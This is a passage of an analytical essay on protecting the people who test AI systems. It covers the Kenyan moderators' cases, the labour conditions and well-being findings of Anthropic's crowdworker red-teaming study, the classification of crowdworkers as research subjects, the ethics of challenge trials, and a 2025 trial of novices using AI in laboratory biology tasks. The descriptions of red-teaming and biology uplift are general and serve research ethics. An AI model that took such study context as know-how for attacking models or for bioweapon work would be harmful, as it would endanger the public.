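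The labour court was due to rule in February 2026 but postponed its decision, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's chronology of the case. In April the court ordered a Meta director to appear for cross-examination about a statement she had made for the company. This order was procedural and did not decide the case, although allAfrica's *Kenya* reported in its headline that the court had backed the moderators. One moderator said that the group was still receiving no mental health care and that most of them were getting worse.

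The case returned to court on 19 October 2026, more than four years after Motaung sued, with the moderators still waiting for a decision on their injuries. Radio Generation's *184 former Facebook moderators take Meta labour dispute to court* (2026) lists allegations that include human trafficking, union-busting and the intentional infliction of mental harm, and raises the question of whether recruiters told people enough about the job before they accepted it.

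### Anthropic's 2022 study of crowdworkers

Anthropic recruited its own testers. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, report that 324 crowdworkers in the United States made 38,961 attacks on the company's models. Of these, 307 workers came through Mechanical Turk and 17 through Upwork, a site for freelancers.

Workers first read a warning about the content they might see and agreed to the terms. They then wrote a short plan for an attack and held a conversation with a model, usually up to four turns long. At each turn the model offered two replies, and the worker picked the more harmful one. Anthropic used these choices to train a system that scores how harmless a reply is. The method was efficient, but it doubled the number of replies workers had to read. Five conversations made up one task, and workers could take on as many tasks as they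 liked.

Anthropic gave workers example topics but let them choose their own, and told them to stay within their own tolerance for risk. It also suggested breaks, time limits and alternating with less harmful work. Workers who couldn't bear to read about sexual abuse could avoid the subject, an option that members of Sama's sexual abuse team did not obviously have. But letting workers choose left gaps in the test. For example, nobody tried to make the models write malicious code. A developer that needs to cover every kind of harm will eventually have to assign the topics that nobody chooses.

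Anthropic paid Mechanical Turk workers between $7.50 and $9.50 for each set of five conversations. The researchers found that people could finish at least two sets an hour, so they earned at least $15 an hour, which was the minimum wage in California. Specialists in online safety had advised paying for time rather than by quota, because quotas add stress, but Anthropic could not do this on Mechanical Turk. To earn more, some workers found a formula, such as asking for an insult that begins with a given letter, and reused it with small changes.

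The average worker made about 120 attacks, but about 50 people made 80% of the total, or roughly 620 each. At two sets an hour, that is about 60 hours of trying to make a model say vile things. Testers rated about 35% of attacks as successful, so a person in this group may have produced more than 200 harmful conversations. If the work injured anyone, these 50 people are the most likely to have suffered, but Ganguli and colleagues report no separate figures on how they felt.

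After the attacks, Anthropic paid a smaller group to review 1,000 of the transcripts, with three people reading each one. The researchers considered reviewing riskier than attacking because the reviewers had not written the conversations and could not predict their contents. They therefore restricted the job to Upwork freelancers, who earned at least $20 an hour, and let them preview and skip transcripts. Reviewers and researchers also talked daily in a shared chat channel.

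Only the reviewers received the well-being survey. Anthropic asked how strongly the work had made them feel each of ten emotions, from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("very"), and got 49 responses from a pool of 15 people. The average was 0.31 for upset, 0.24 for ashamed and 0.24 for afraid. Positive feelings averaged higher, at 0.92 for inspired and 1.73 for attentive. In their comments, some reviewers called the tasks fun and asked for more.

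Ganguli and colleagues conclude that red team members enjoyed the work and had no significant negative emotions. For the people who made the attacks, that conclusion rests on informal feedback, since the published ratings are about reading transcripts, not provoking models. This also weakens the remark by Pendse and colleagues that the red-teamers whose well-being Anthropic tracked felt positive.

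Even for reviewers, the survey can't rule out serious distress. An average of 0.31 over 49 responses adds up to about 15 points. Fifteen reports of mild upset would produce that total, but so would three responses at the top of the scale and one just below it. Answering was optional, so anyone who felt bad could have skipped the survey or left the work. Anthropic took no measurements before the work began and reports none from the following months. Reviewers also sent their answers to the client who decided whether they would get more work, which may have encouraged them to report feeling better than they did, even though Anthropic removed names from the responses.

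| | Sama labellers | Anthropic attackers | Anthropic reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | About 36 | 324 | 15 in the survey pool |
| Who chose the subject | OpenAI | The worker | Anthropic drew a random sample |
| Way to avoid bad material | Disputed | Choose another topic | Preview and skip |
| Pay | $1.32 to $2 an hour after tax, according to TIME | $7.50 to $9.50 per five conversations (Mechanical Turk) | At least $20 an hour |
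| Evidence about distress | Four interviews | Informal feedback | 49 survey responses |

Part of the gap in pay reflects the cost of living in the two countries, but Anthropic's workers earned at least a legal minimum wage, while the junior workers at Sama apparently earned less than a Nairobi receptionist. Press interviews probably overstate distress because people who talk to a reporter often have a grievance, and a client's survey probably understates it because people who respond often want more work. An employer can't use either project to estimate what share of workers will come to harm. Anthropic did show that a client who deals directly with workers can build warnings and ways to skip material into the task.

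### Whether crowdworkers are workers or research participants

A research participant is entitled to protections that a worker may lack, such as ethics review. *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers* (Kaushik, Lipton and London, 2022) examines whether crowdworkers count as human subjects under the Common Rule, the US regulations on research with people. A living person is a human subject under these regulations if a researcher obtains information *about* them through intervention or interaction, and then uses, studies or analyses it.

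If researchers randomly assign crowdworkers to two ways of writing exam questions and compare the results, the data are about the workers, who are therefore human subjects. If the workers instead mark the nouns and verbs in a text, the information comes from them but is about the text. Kaushik and colleagues think that most labelling is of this second kind and that the people who do it are assistants to the research team.

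Their argument begins with the premise that the same task should have the same status whoever does it. Researchers sometimes label data themselves, so either they and the crowdworkers who do the same work are all human subjects, or none of them are. Nobody thinks that researchers who label their own data are experimenting on themselves. And if supplying useful information were enough to make someone a subject, every member of every research team would be one, which is absurd.

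Research rules that cover workers only when the data are about them work well for tasks such as labelling nouns and verbs. They are less reassuring when the text describes torture, because whether the data are about the worker has very little to do with how much the task can hurt. Kaushik and colleagues accept that workers outside the research rules can face real risks, and discuss a project in which crowdworkers tried to get unsafe replies from a chatbot. They argue that employment and workplace safety law should protect such workers.

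McKee (2023), a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues in *Human Participants in AI Research* that treating labellers as participants would bring oversight that could reduce unnecessary harm, and that recent incidents in crowdsourced work make a strong case for doing so. He also warns that technology companies may ask participants to sign confidentiality agreements. Even if an agreement allows people to report harm, its legal language may frighten them into keeping quiet.

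Kaushik and colleagues also identify a loophole in ethics review. One team can collect data from crowdworkers, remove the names and publish it without studying the workers. Another team can then analyse the published data to learn about those workers without contacting them. Neither project may need review, although a single team that did both would. They propose adding the word "releases" to the Common Rule so that publishing such data would also trigger review. Because one team could exploit the same gap by splitting its project in two, they also want review boards to look at whole groups of related studies.

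Anthropic's study shows how hard it is to tell whether a project is research on human participants. The workers' attacks were about the models, but the researchers also gathered information about people. They estimated how effective each worker was, collected demographic details from 115 of them and surveyed the reviewers' feelings. They published the attacks with an anonymous number for each worker, so other researchers could compare individuals. By the test in Kaushik and colleagues' paper, at least part of the project seems to qualify as research on human participants. Anthropic carried out what it calls informal, internal ethical review.

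An independent board might have asked for a limit on the number of attacks per person, or for a follow-up with the 50 busiest testers. It could have done much less for the labellers at Sama. As research participants, they would have had a clearer explanation beforehand and the right to stop, but no right to a decent wage or a union. Employment law can provide those, as well as compensation for injury, but the Nairobi cases show how long a worker may wait for compensation. Crowdworkers whom the law treats as self-employed may be unable to claim it.

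Kaushik and colleagues are probably right about how to classify most labelling, but their argument doesn't justify exempting hazardous tasks from independent scrutiny. A company could send its plan for labelling abusive text to an outside committee without classifying the workers as research subjects, and they would keep their rights as employees.

AI researchers have not usually reported such scrutiny. McKee used a language model to examine papers published at two large AI conferences between 2021 and 2023. Among those that collected data from people, 25.8% reported ethics review, 17.5% reported consent and 24.6% reported payment. At one conference, 53.6% of the relevant papers reported ethics review, compared with 9.9% at the other. Researchers may have taken these steps without reporting them, but readers cannot check.

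### Complaints and supplier standards in 2026

Sama stopped doing moderation and text work in 2023 but continued to label data for AI systems, including for Meta. In April 2026 Meta ended a major contract, and Sama announced that 1,108 workers in Nairobi would lose their jobs, according to Associated Press' *Former Meta contractor Sama to lay off more than 1,000 workers* (2026). The report doesn't link the layoffs to disturbing content, but they show how much a client can affect people it doesn't employ, and why a worker might hesitate to complain about a contractor's biggest customer.

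Muthoni, in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*, reports a new suit by former moderators against Meta and Sama, in which one employee describes intimidation and the dismissal of people who did not comply. Nabiswa, in *Outsourcing boom faces scrutiny over cost of digital labour*, reports that more than 100 former workers are seeking accountability. In November 2026 The Oversight Lab, an African human rights organisation, called for compensation, investigations and tighter regulation of outsourcing. It complained that workers are left to pursue the contractor while the client benefits, according to Ngugi (2026) in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*. These are allegations, mostly about social media moderation, and they can't show how common such conditions are among people who label data for AI companies today.

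Clients set standards for their suppliers. Meta says that its contractors must pay above the industry standard in their local market and provide on-site support from trained practitioners. Sama has said that it paid four times the local minimum wage and offered unlimited mental health support. The moderators in Nairobi, however, describe watching abuse and killings for hours without enough access to counsellors. A court may decide who is right, but disputes like this will continue as long as clients rely on contractors' own word that they meet the standards.

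The Partnership on AI, a coalition of AI organisations that includes OpenAI, has warned about data workers' precarious conditions. Its voluntary guidance for companies that buy data work recommends paying at least a local living wage, piloting tasks before full-scale work begins and giving workers a way to raise problems. For violent or sexual material, the Sama case suggests further terms: a daily limit on exposure, paid time for counselling, the right to change tasks without losing pay, and payment to workers if the client or the contractor ends the contract early. The client would also need to hear from workers directly, without their managers present.

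### Unpaid volunteers at public events

Public red-teaming events don't use contractors and usually don't pay participants. At the DEF CON hacker convention in August 2023, more than 2,000 people attacked chatbots from several companies in 50-minute sessions and competed for points. They were much freer to leave than the workers in Nairobi because they wouldn't lose income, and an hour at a convention involves much less exposure than months of shifts.

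Kim and colleagues screened applicants for trauma symptoms and still found that a short session can upset people. Organisers will find such screening difficult at an event that admits anyone who queues, and they may never learn that somebody went home distressed. They can at least warn people about the content, let them choose their topics as Anthropic did, and give them someone to contact afterwards.

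## What deliberate-infection trials show about volunteering for risk

People who volunteer to attack a chatbot at a convention may find the hour upsetting. Medicine has much longer experience with volunteers who accept a small chance of dying. In a challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect healthy people to test a vaccine or study a disease. The volunteers seldom benefit medically, so the case for the trial depends on their consent and on what other people gain.

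*Assessing Risk Thresholds in Controlled Human Infection Models (CHIM)* (Nord‐Bronzyk, Young and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 276 challenge trials from 1980 to 2021. More than 15,000 people took part, and researchers reported 24 serious adverse events, no deaths and no permanent damage. But zero deaths among 15,000 people can't rule out a true risk of death of up to about 1 in 5,000, and *Human infection challenge studies in endemic settings and/or low-income and middle-income countries* raises the possibility that some later complications went unpublished. Researchers also tended to choose diseases they understood. *Progress and Pitfalls in the Quest for Effective SARS-CoV-2 (COVID-19) Vaccines* points out that for typhoid they had decades of research and an antibiotic that could stop the infection. They had neither for COVID-19 in early 2020.

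### The 2020 proposal

A new vaccine normally has to pass a phase 3 trial, in which researchers give several thousand people either the vaccine or a placebo and wait until enough of them have caught the disease to compare the groups. In March 2020, when a coronavirus vaccine seemed at least 12 to 18 months away, Eyal, Lipsitch and Smith (2020) proposed avoiding this wait by deliberately infecting volunteers, in *Human Challenge Studies to Accelerate Coronavirus Vaccine Licensure*.

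Researchers would first find a dose that infected most unvaccinated volunteers without making them sicker than people of the same age who caught the virus naturally. They would then randomly give about 100 volunteers the vaccine or a placebo, allow time for an immune response, and expose everyone to the virus. Some experimental vaccines against related coronaviruses had made the disease worse in animals, so the researchers would infect small groups one after another and stop if this vaccine did the same in volunteers. If the vaccine worked, at least 3,000 people, including the elderly and the chronically ill, would receive it in an ordinary short-term safety study.

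Eyal and colleagues gave six reasons the risk to volunteers would be low. The trial would take only healthy people aged 20 to 45, and the vaccine might protect some of them. Many would probably have caught the virus anyway, especially if researchers recruited in places where it was spreading fast. Doctors would watch the volunteers closely and guarantee them care even if hospital care became scarce, and new drugs might be available by then. Joining the trial might therefore add little to a volunteer's risk of death, or even lower it.

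The weakest of these claims is that volunteers would have caught the virus anyway. Someone who stayed out of a successful trial might have avoided the virus until the vaccine arrived, or caught it later, when doctors knew more about treating it. The faster a trial delivers a vaccine, the less of the volunteers' risk its organisers can discount as risk they would have faced anyway.

### The British trial of 2021

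Britain's government commissioned a different study, which *Human challenge models for vaccine development* describes as the first challenge trial set up and run during a pandemic. It was designed to find a dose that would safely infect more than half of the volunteers and to record what the virus did in them, not to test a vaccine.

*Safety, tolerability and viral kinetics during SARS-CoV-2 human challenge in young adults* (Killingley, Mann and colleagues, 2022) reports that of the 26,937 people who registered online, the team telephoned 6,135, assessed 187 and inoculated 36, all aged 18 to 29. The assessment included chest X-rays, heart scans, lung tests and blood tests, to exclude anyone with a known risk factor for severe illness. Each volunteer received nose drops containing a tenth of the starting dose that a World Health Organization advisory group had recommended.

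The volunteers stayed in separate rooms at the Royal Free Hospital in London, where air pressure kept the virus from drifting out and doctors monitored them around the clock. The team infected three people first and then seven more. It planned to give these ten the antiviral drug remdesivir once two consecutive swabs detected the virus, and six received it. An independent safety board reviewed the results before the team continued without the drug, again starting with three people. The doctors had also written down which symptoms, scan results and oxygen levels would trigger antibody treatment, which nobody needed.

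Eighteen people became infected. Sixteen had mild to moderate symptoms, and there were no serious adverse events. Fifteen had some disturbance of their sense of smell, and nine of those lost it completely for a time. After 180 days, five still reported a problem, although tests could detect it in only one of them, who was improving.

The volunteers also took 11 computerised tests of memory, reaction time and reasoning for a year. Trender, Hellyer and colleagues (2024), in *Changes in memory and cognition during the SARS-CoV-2 human challenge study*, found that infected volunteers still scored slightly lower than uninfected ones at the end of that year, after allowing for each person's earlier scores. The researchers had predicted that any gap would close by then. None of the volunteers had noticed a lasting problem. The groups were small, and the researchers couldn't choose at random which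 of the inoculated people became infected, so infection may not explain the whole difference. A consent form written in early 2021 could not have told volunteers about this result, which wasn't yet known.

British regulators did not class the study as a clinical trial because it tested no medicine. The researchers still went to a specialist ethics committee and appointed the independent safety board. A company that runs an uplift study outside the legal definition of research could do the same.

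### Expected deaths and claimed benefit

The expected number of deaths in a trial is each volunteer's risk of death multiplied by the number of volunteers. Nord-Bronzyk and colleagues collect three published estimates of that risk for healthy young people. The first comes from the early debate about whether to allow such trials, the second from 1 Day Sooner, a charity that campaigns for challenge volunteers, and the third from Eyal and Wendler, who wrote after the virus had become much less lethal.

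| Estimate | Risk of death | Expected deaths, 100 volunteers | Expected deaths, 36 volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the pandemic | 0.03% | 0.03 | 0.011 |
| 1 Day Sooner, 2021 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.0036 |
| Eyal and Wendler, 2025 | 1 in 537,634 | 0.0002 | 0.00007 |

At the highest estimate, researchers would expect about one death for every 33 times they ran the 100-person vaccine study. The real risk was probably lower, because the estimates reflect infections outside a trial, without screening or constant monitoring, and because only half of the British volunteers became infected. But the table leaves out the volunteers that the 2020 proposal also needed for its dose-finding stage.

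Eyal and colleagues thought that an earlier vaccine might save thousands or conceivably millions of lives. If it saved 1,000, the trial would need only a 3 in 100,000 chance of producing an earlier vaccine for the expected lives saved to equal the 0.03 expected deaths.

Few ethicists would accept a trial whose expected benefit to the public only equals the expected harm to participants. In a framework that Nord‐Bronzyk and colleagues describe, Williams and colleagues suggest that the expected benefit should be 1,000 times the expected harm for risks that a review board considers high but that are below 1%. Under that rule, the trial would have to save 30 lives on average, which a 3% chance of saving 1,000 would achieve. Eyal and colleagues could reasonably have believed in March 2020 that their proposal met this standard.

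The British trial provided none of that benefit, because vaccines had already arrived by the ordinary route. The team had to turn away 217 of the people it telephoned because they had been vaccinated. The trial did produce knowledge, for example that rapid tests taken twice a week would catch an infection before the person had shed most of the live virus. To compare that knowledge with 0.011 expected deaths, someone would have to estimate how many infections the resulting advice prevented.

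### Whether consent can justify any level of risk

Eyal and colleagues argue that many interventions that would otherwise be forbidden are permissible when adults agree to them with full understanding. Society lets people join volunteer fire brigades and give a kidney to a relative, for example. The trial would test volunteers repeatedly on whether they understood the risks. It would exclude children, even though the virus was milder in them, because their consent would be less reliable. Eyal and colleagues did not think consent was enough, so they also asked whether the researchers had minimised the risks and kept them below an acceptable maximum.

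*Exploring the ethics of tuberculosis human challenge models* describes a libertarian view that any research risk is justifiable if capable adults validly consent to it, and notes that this view has little support. Segal and Wendler (2024) observe in *The Normative Power of Consent and Limits on Research Risks* that regulations around the world set no limit on the risks consenting adults may take in research, yet most review committees regard some risks as too high.

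*SARS-CoV-2 challenge studies* lists several reasons to limit the risk to participants. Researchers may owe participants a special duty of protection, like the one doctors owe patients. Everyone's basic interests deserve equal concern, including those of people willing to sacrifice them. And a death might destroy public trust in research. Segal and Wendler object that the argument from trust applies only if the public finds out, so it would wrongly imply that keeping a very dangerous study secret makes it more acceptable. The objection matters for AI companies because they can make testers and participants sign confidentiality agreements.

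There is no agreement on how much risk volunteers should be allowed to take. The Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences, whose guidelines many countries use, gives examples rather than a number. It says researchers may not deliberately infect healthy people with anthrax or Ebola, even if doing so would produce an effective vaccine. The philosopher David Resnik proposes a maximum 1% chance of serious harm, such as death or permanent disability. Nord‐Bronzyk and colleagues note that this is roughly an American's lifetime risk of dying in a car crash, which is 1 in 95. The limit is very permissive, because a volunteer would take the same risk in a few weeks, and a 100-person study at the limit would, on average, kill or disable one participant.

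Robert Steel, another philosopher, rejects ceilings on risk that exist to protect people from their own choices. He judges a study by whether its goals and its way of selecting people fit the values of those who enrol. But if a committee may not overrule a volunteer because the risk is high, it is hard to see why it may do so because the benefit is too small. Nord‐Bronzyk and colleagues point out that a consistent libertarian would also have to give up the requirement of enough benefit, which almost every ethics committee applies.

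Williams and colleagues take a middle position. They set no maximum risk, but the benefit they require rises steeply once the risk of death exceeds 1%. A 10% risk would need an expected benefit 100,000 times the expected harm. This seems better than a single cut-off if someone can estimate the risk. When nobody can, volunteers don't know what they are agreeing to, so their consent justifies less.

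Experts may not be the best people to decide alone how much risk volunteers can take. Nord‐Bronzyk and colleagues report that Grimwade and colleagues surveyed members of the British public and specialists in deliberate-infection trials. At every level of risk, the specialists were more willing than the public to let people take part.

### Payment and undue inducement

The British volunteers could receive up to £4,565. According to Trender and colleagues, the researchers calculated this amount from a national formula and the living wage to compensate people for their time and inconvenience, including at least 17 days in quarantine, not to reward them for accepting danger.

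Committees limit payment mainly because they fear undue inducement, an offer so attractive that people accept a risk they would refuse if they were thinking clearly. Christine Grady, a bioethicist quoted in *Compensation for cures*, warns that large sums can "distort judgment and push people toward deception". *Compensation for cures* replies that if volunteers understand the risks, a committee that knows little about their lives is no better placed than they are to make the decision.

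Experiments can partly test the worry that payment distorts judgment. In *An experimental test of whether financial incentives constitute undue inducement in decision-making*, Ambuehl (2024) offered 671 American students either $3 or $30 to eat insects such as mealworms and mole crickets. Before deciding, most could choose between a video on reasons to eat insects and one on reasons not to. The higher offer raised the share who picked the encouraging video from 81.2% to 88.7%, so money affected which information people looked for.

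After the students had decided, Ambuehl had them look at, touch and smell the insects and then name the lowest price they would accept. If a student had agreed to eat a cricket for $30 but now wanted $45, the decision counted as a $15 mistake. About a fifth of choices were mistakes at the lower payment and just under a tenth at the higher one. A more cautious analysis found that the higher payment increased losses as well as gains, but neither analysis supported allowing the activity at $3 and forbidding it at $30. In a second experiment, 406 people could take between €20 and €80 for risking €100. Many chose badly, but not much more often when the pay was higher.

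These results are only modest evidence against a cap on payment, because regretting eating a cricket is much less serious than losing one's sense of smell. *The ethical permissibility of financial incentives* cites research on medical trials in which large payments did not change how people perceived the risks, and some evidence that large payments make people more cautious, perhaps because they take a generous offer as a sign of danger.

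Grady's other concern, deception, is harder to dismiss. Palacios and Shah (2019), in *When could human challenge trials be deployed to combat emerging infectious diseases?*, mention that well-paid volunteers might lie or hide something that would disqualify them. The British team could check many answers with blood tests and scans. Researchers who want to keep traumatised people out of a red-teaming study have little to go on besides a questionnaire, and someone who needs the money can lie on it.

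Low payment can also be unfair to volunteers, because other people benefit from a risk that nobody paid the volunteers to take. *Payment in challenge studies* (Grimwade, Savulescu and colleagues, 2020) proposes paying for the risk itself. Its main finding, as summarised in *Should practice and policy be revised to allow for risk-proportional payment* (Jamrozik and Selgelid, 2020), is that members of the public support payment in proportion to risk, plus compensation afterwards for lasting harm. Jamrozik and Selgelid add that the change might make only a small difference to what volunteers receive in the kinds of trial that committees now accept. In *An Ethical Analysis of Public Attitudes towards Controlled Human Infection Studies*, a survey of 612 people in Singapore, 80% named the risk of serious side effects as the most important factor in setting payment. An AI company could offer compensation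 for lasting harm immediately, but it would struggle to pay in proportion to risk because nobody has measured most of the risks involved.

### Altruism and the value of the result

Many challenge volunteers want to help other people, so their defenders compare them with firefighters and organ donors rather than skydivers. The comparison with firefighters is imperfect because a firefighter can usually see whose life is in danger, whereas a trial helps people only if the science works, a company makes the product and governments distribute it. Evans (2020), in *Human Infection Challenge Studies*, therefore argues that a possible benefit isn't enough and that the organisers need some reason to expect it to happen.

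A panel of experts applied a similar standard to Zika, a virus that is mild in most adults but can severely damage a fetus. In 2016, researchers proposed infecting healthy American volunteers with it. The possible funders asked the panel for advice, and in February 2017 it called the trial premature, partly because ordinary vaccine studies were already under way and the trial might have added little. Within about a year, the outbreaks had shrunk so much that ordinary trials of a vaccine's effectiveness no longer looked feasible. Palacios and Shah concluded that a deliberate-infection trial could now be very valuable. A committee's judgment about a trial's social value can therefore become outdated quickly, in either direction.

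In AI testing, a result is valuable only if someone can act on it. A participant in an uplift study may believe that a company will use the findings to decide whether to release a model. If the company has already fixed the release date, or will keep the findings to itself, the participant is taking a risk for much less benefit than they think. Researchers could state in the consent form who will see the result and which decisions it could still change.

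### Researchers who go first

Some people would trust a dangerous experiment more if the researchers tried it on themselves. The Nuremberg Code, which American judges wrote in 1947 at the end of a trial of Nazi doctors who had experimented on prisoners, includes a version of this idea. The Code begins by requiring voluntary consent. Article 5 forbids any experiment where there is prior reason to expect death or disabling injury, "except, perhaps," where the doctors who run it are also subjects.

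Palacios and Shah explain that this exception was meant to avoid condemning the American army doctor Walter Reed and his colleagues, whose experiments in the early 1900s proved that mosquitoes carry yellow fever. Members of the research team had taken part as subjects, and one investigator died.

One argument for researchers going first is that they understand the danger better than anyone they recruit and are harder to accuse of using other people. But Palacios and Shah doubt that this protects anybody. A junior investigator may not feel free to refuse when a superior runs the study. Researchers may also overrate the importance of their own work, and a scientist's willingness to sacrifice her own interests does not justify risking someone else's. Codes in wide use today have not kept the wording of Article 5 of the Nuremberg Code. Article 5 also sets no threshold for the probability of death,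 and a strict reading might rule out ordinary early drug trials, where that probability is very small.

Self-experiments are also poor evidence of safety. In 1956 a researcher named Bearcroft infected himself with Zika and noted only very mild, short-lived symptoms. His experiment could not have revealed the danger to a fetus. Similarly, an AI researcher who tries a chatbot's laboratory instructions may avoid injury by spotting an error that would hurt a beginner. A researcher who finds a chatbot unpersuasive has learned very little about its effect on someone who is lonely.

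### People outside the trial

Volunteers can consent to risk only for themselves. The Zika panel's other reason for delay was that volunteers might infect their sexual partners, and through them a fetus. In 2016, people were thought to stay infectious for up to six months, far longer than the two weeks volunteers were due to spend in a clinic. Researchers later lowered that estimate to about 30 days, which made precautions more realistic. Asking partners to consent as well would have helped only with those the researchers could identify in advance.

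The British trial dealt with the risk to other people by isolating all its volunteers. They stayed for at least 14 days after being given the virus, and everyone who became infected had to stay up to five days longer because swabs still picked up too much viral material. Most still had traces when they left, but the team found no live virus in anyone after day 12. Since live virus is what can infect others, the researchers could let people go with some confidence.

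Researchers can quarantine an infected volunteer until tests show they are no longer contagious, but they can't quarantine someone who has learned how to make part of a biological weapon until they forget it. The risk falls on the public, who can't consent, so researchers have to reduce it before the study starts by vetting participants and choosing a harmless task that requires similar skills. If neither is possible, the participant's willingness doesn't justify the risk to the public.

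### What AI testing often lacks

Nord‐Bronzyk and colleagues suggest that their points may extend to all research that offers participants no treatment. Uplift studies and persuasion experiments fit that description, but the paper's examples are medical, as are those of Eyal and colleagues and of Palacios and Shah, so applying the arguments to AI is an inference. It depends on four features of a good challenge trial: a known hazard, a measured probability of harm, a treatment, and an end to the exposure.

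The British researchers knew which strain of the virus they were using and gave every volunteer the same dose. But two people who spend an hour with an unreleased AI model may see very different things. The developer may also change the model during the study, which would make earlier participants' experience a weaker guide to the risk for later ones.

Ethicists could debate a 0.03% risk of death from COVID-19 because so many people had already caught it that the risk could be estimated. There is no comparable record of the risks to AI testers and study participants. None of the 20 people who red-teamed a chatbot in the South Korean study reported sustained distress, but with so few people the true rate could still be as high as 14%. Resnik's ceiling for lasting serious harm is 1% of participants. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is lower than that, researchers would need to follow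 about 300 people and find no cases. Until someone does this, review boards can only guess whether AI testing meets a numerical limit.

The British trial's treatment was not perfect either. Remdesivir made no detectable difference in the few people who received it, and the doctors never used the antibodies they held in reserve. But they knew which signs to look for, how often to check and what to do next. People distressed by testing AI systems can get counselling, and debriefing may correct a false belief. But neither counselling nor debriefing removes dangerous knowledge, and few studies specify in advance what level of distress or dependence should make the researchers step in.

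Infections usually end, although the smell and memory results show that their effects can last longer. Testers remember what they have read, and participants who become dependent on a chatbot may remain so if they can keep using a similar product at home.

An AI tester can stop at once, whereas an infected volunteer who withdraws from a challenge trial is still infected and contagious. Most red-teaming also carries no realistic risk of death. Organisers of AI testing usually know less about the danger they ask people to accept than organisers of challenge trials do, but this does not mean that AI testing is more dangerous.

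Some of the British precautions would transfer easily to AI testing. A laboratory could start with three participants, check on them a week later and ask an independent board before recruiting more. It could also write down its stopping rules beforehand and follow everyone for a year. All the British volunteers attended all five follow-up visits, so a year of follow-up is not too much to ask.

### Employees who volunteer

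The British team had about 750 applicants for every place, so anyone who changed their mind could leave without harming the study. Their employer didn't have to know, either. An AI company that asks its own staff for volunteers can't offer the same freedom. In a team of six, everyone notices who said no, and the person asking may also decide on promotions. Palacios and Shah's concern about junior investigators applies directly, even if the manager doesn't intend to pressure anyone.

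Other employees volunteer because they believe in the work, and they may sincerely want to take a risk if they think it could prevent a catastrophe. On Steel's view, this is a reason to let them, since they share the study's goals. But they are also the people most likely to overestimate what the study will achieve. They may also feel that refusing would betray colleagues or the cause, and lowering the payment doesn't relieve that pressure.

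An employer can reduce both problems by ensuring that no one with power over the volunteers asks them to take part. Someone outside the team should explain the study, take consent and not tell managers who declined. An outside committee should judge whether the likely benefit justifies the risk, because the staff may be too committed to judge it well. If the task doesn't require inside knowledge, the company should recruit from the public instead.

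When a test needs one particular specialist, that person cannot refuse privately. The employer should treat the work as an assigned duty, with the pay, insurance, exposure limits and right to object that go with it, and should not ask the specialist to sign a form saying they volunteered.

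## Volunteers who carry out laboratory biology with AI help

Organisers of laboratory uplift studies can usually recruit beginners from the public instead of using AI companies' own staff. The largest published study of this kind took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Active Site, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do in biology, gave 153 beginners eight weeks in a working laboratory to attempt five tasks that resemble parts of the process for building a virus from its genetic sequence.

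*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial. An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to a group that could also use the leading models of the time from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Nobody taught either group how to do the tasks, and the staff who judged the results did not know which group had produced them.

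### What the trial found

The researchers decided in advance to count how many people completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). With two more finishers, the AI group would have been ahead, at 7.8%.

The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting a beginner's chance of success by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. It doesn't show that AI was useless, but it does count against the large effect the researchers had planned for, a rise from 18.8% to 40.4%.

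Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The researchers would have needed roughly 350 people in each group, more than four times as many as they had, for a 90% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%. This is also an ethical problem, because participants in an undersized study give their time and accept its risks for a less useful answer.

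The researchers had some reason to expect the tasks to be easier, based on their pilot tests and the experts they consulted. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict the result. The 77 included specialists in virology and biosecurity, and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. The median forecast was 12% without AI and 27% with it. Virologists were the least accurate, at 30% and 40%.

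The AI group did better on four of the five separate tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in AI's favour about 6% of the time, just missing the usual 5% cut-off for statistical significance. The gap was wider and statistically significant among people who attended regularly, but leaving out the others undoes some of the balance that random assignment creates. The AI group also succeeded about six days earlier on average. AI probably helped with this task, although the main test doesn't quite support the paper's unqualified claim that it improved performance.

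After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI would multiply a beginner's chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For a beginner with a 20% chance using the internet alone, that would mean a 28% chance with AI, with an interval from 15% to 52%. If the model's assumptions are right, there is about a one in seven chance that AI doesn't help.

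This estimate is weaker evidence than a planned test because the researchers chose the analysis after they knew about the low completion rates. It also covers only one task, with the equipment and materials provided, so it doesn't measure the increase in anyone's chance of making a biological weapon.

People with AI also got further through the tasks, leading at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones, so the 22 results are not independent evidence. In an analysis that accounts for the order of the steps, the probability that AI helped people progress was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

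All these results concern models from mid-2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5, which the companies have since replaced. Hong and colleagues warn against using the trial to estimate the worst that AI could do. No public laboratory trial of this kind seems to have tested 2026 models. After learning the 2025 result, the forecasters predicted that 7% of the AI group would succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. Parry and colleagues point out that AI benchmark scores have exceeded most forecasters' short-term expectations, so these figures could easily be too low.

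### How the researchers treated the participants

The paper describes the measurements in much more detail than it describes the participants' experience. Active Site's summary for general readers, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, adds some information about safety.

| Subject | Reported | Not reported |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Advertisements at Boston-area universities, on social media, on recruitment platforms and at community events | How much the advertisements revealed about the tasks |
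| Screening | Adults with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques, who could follow safety rules | Any background or health check |
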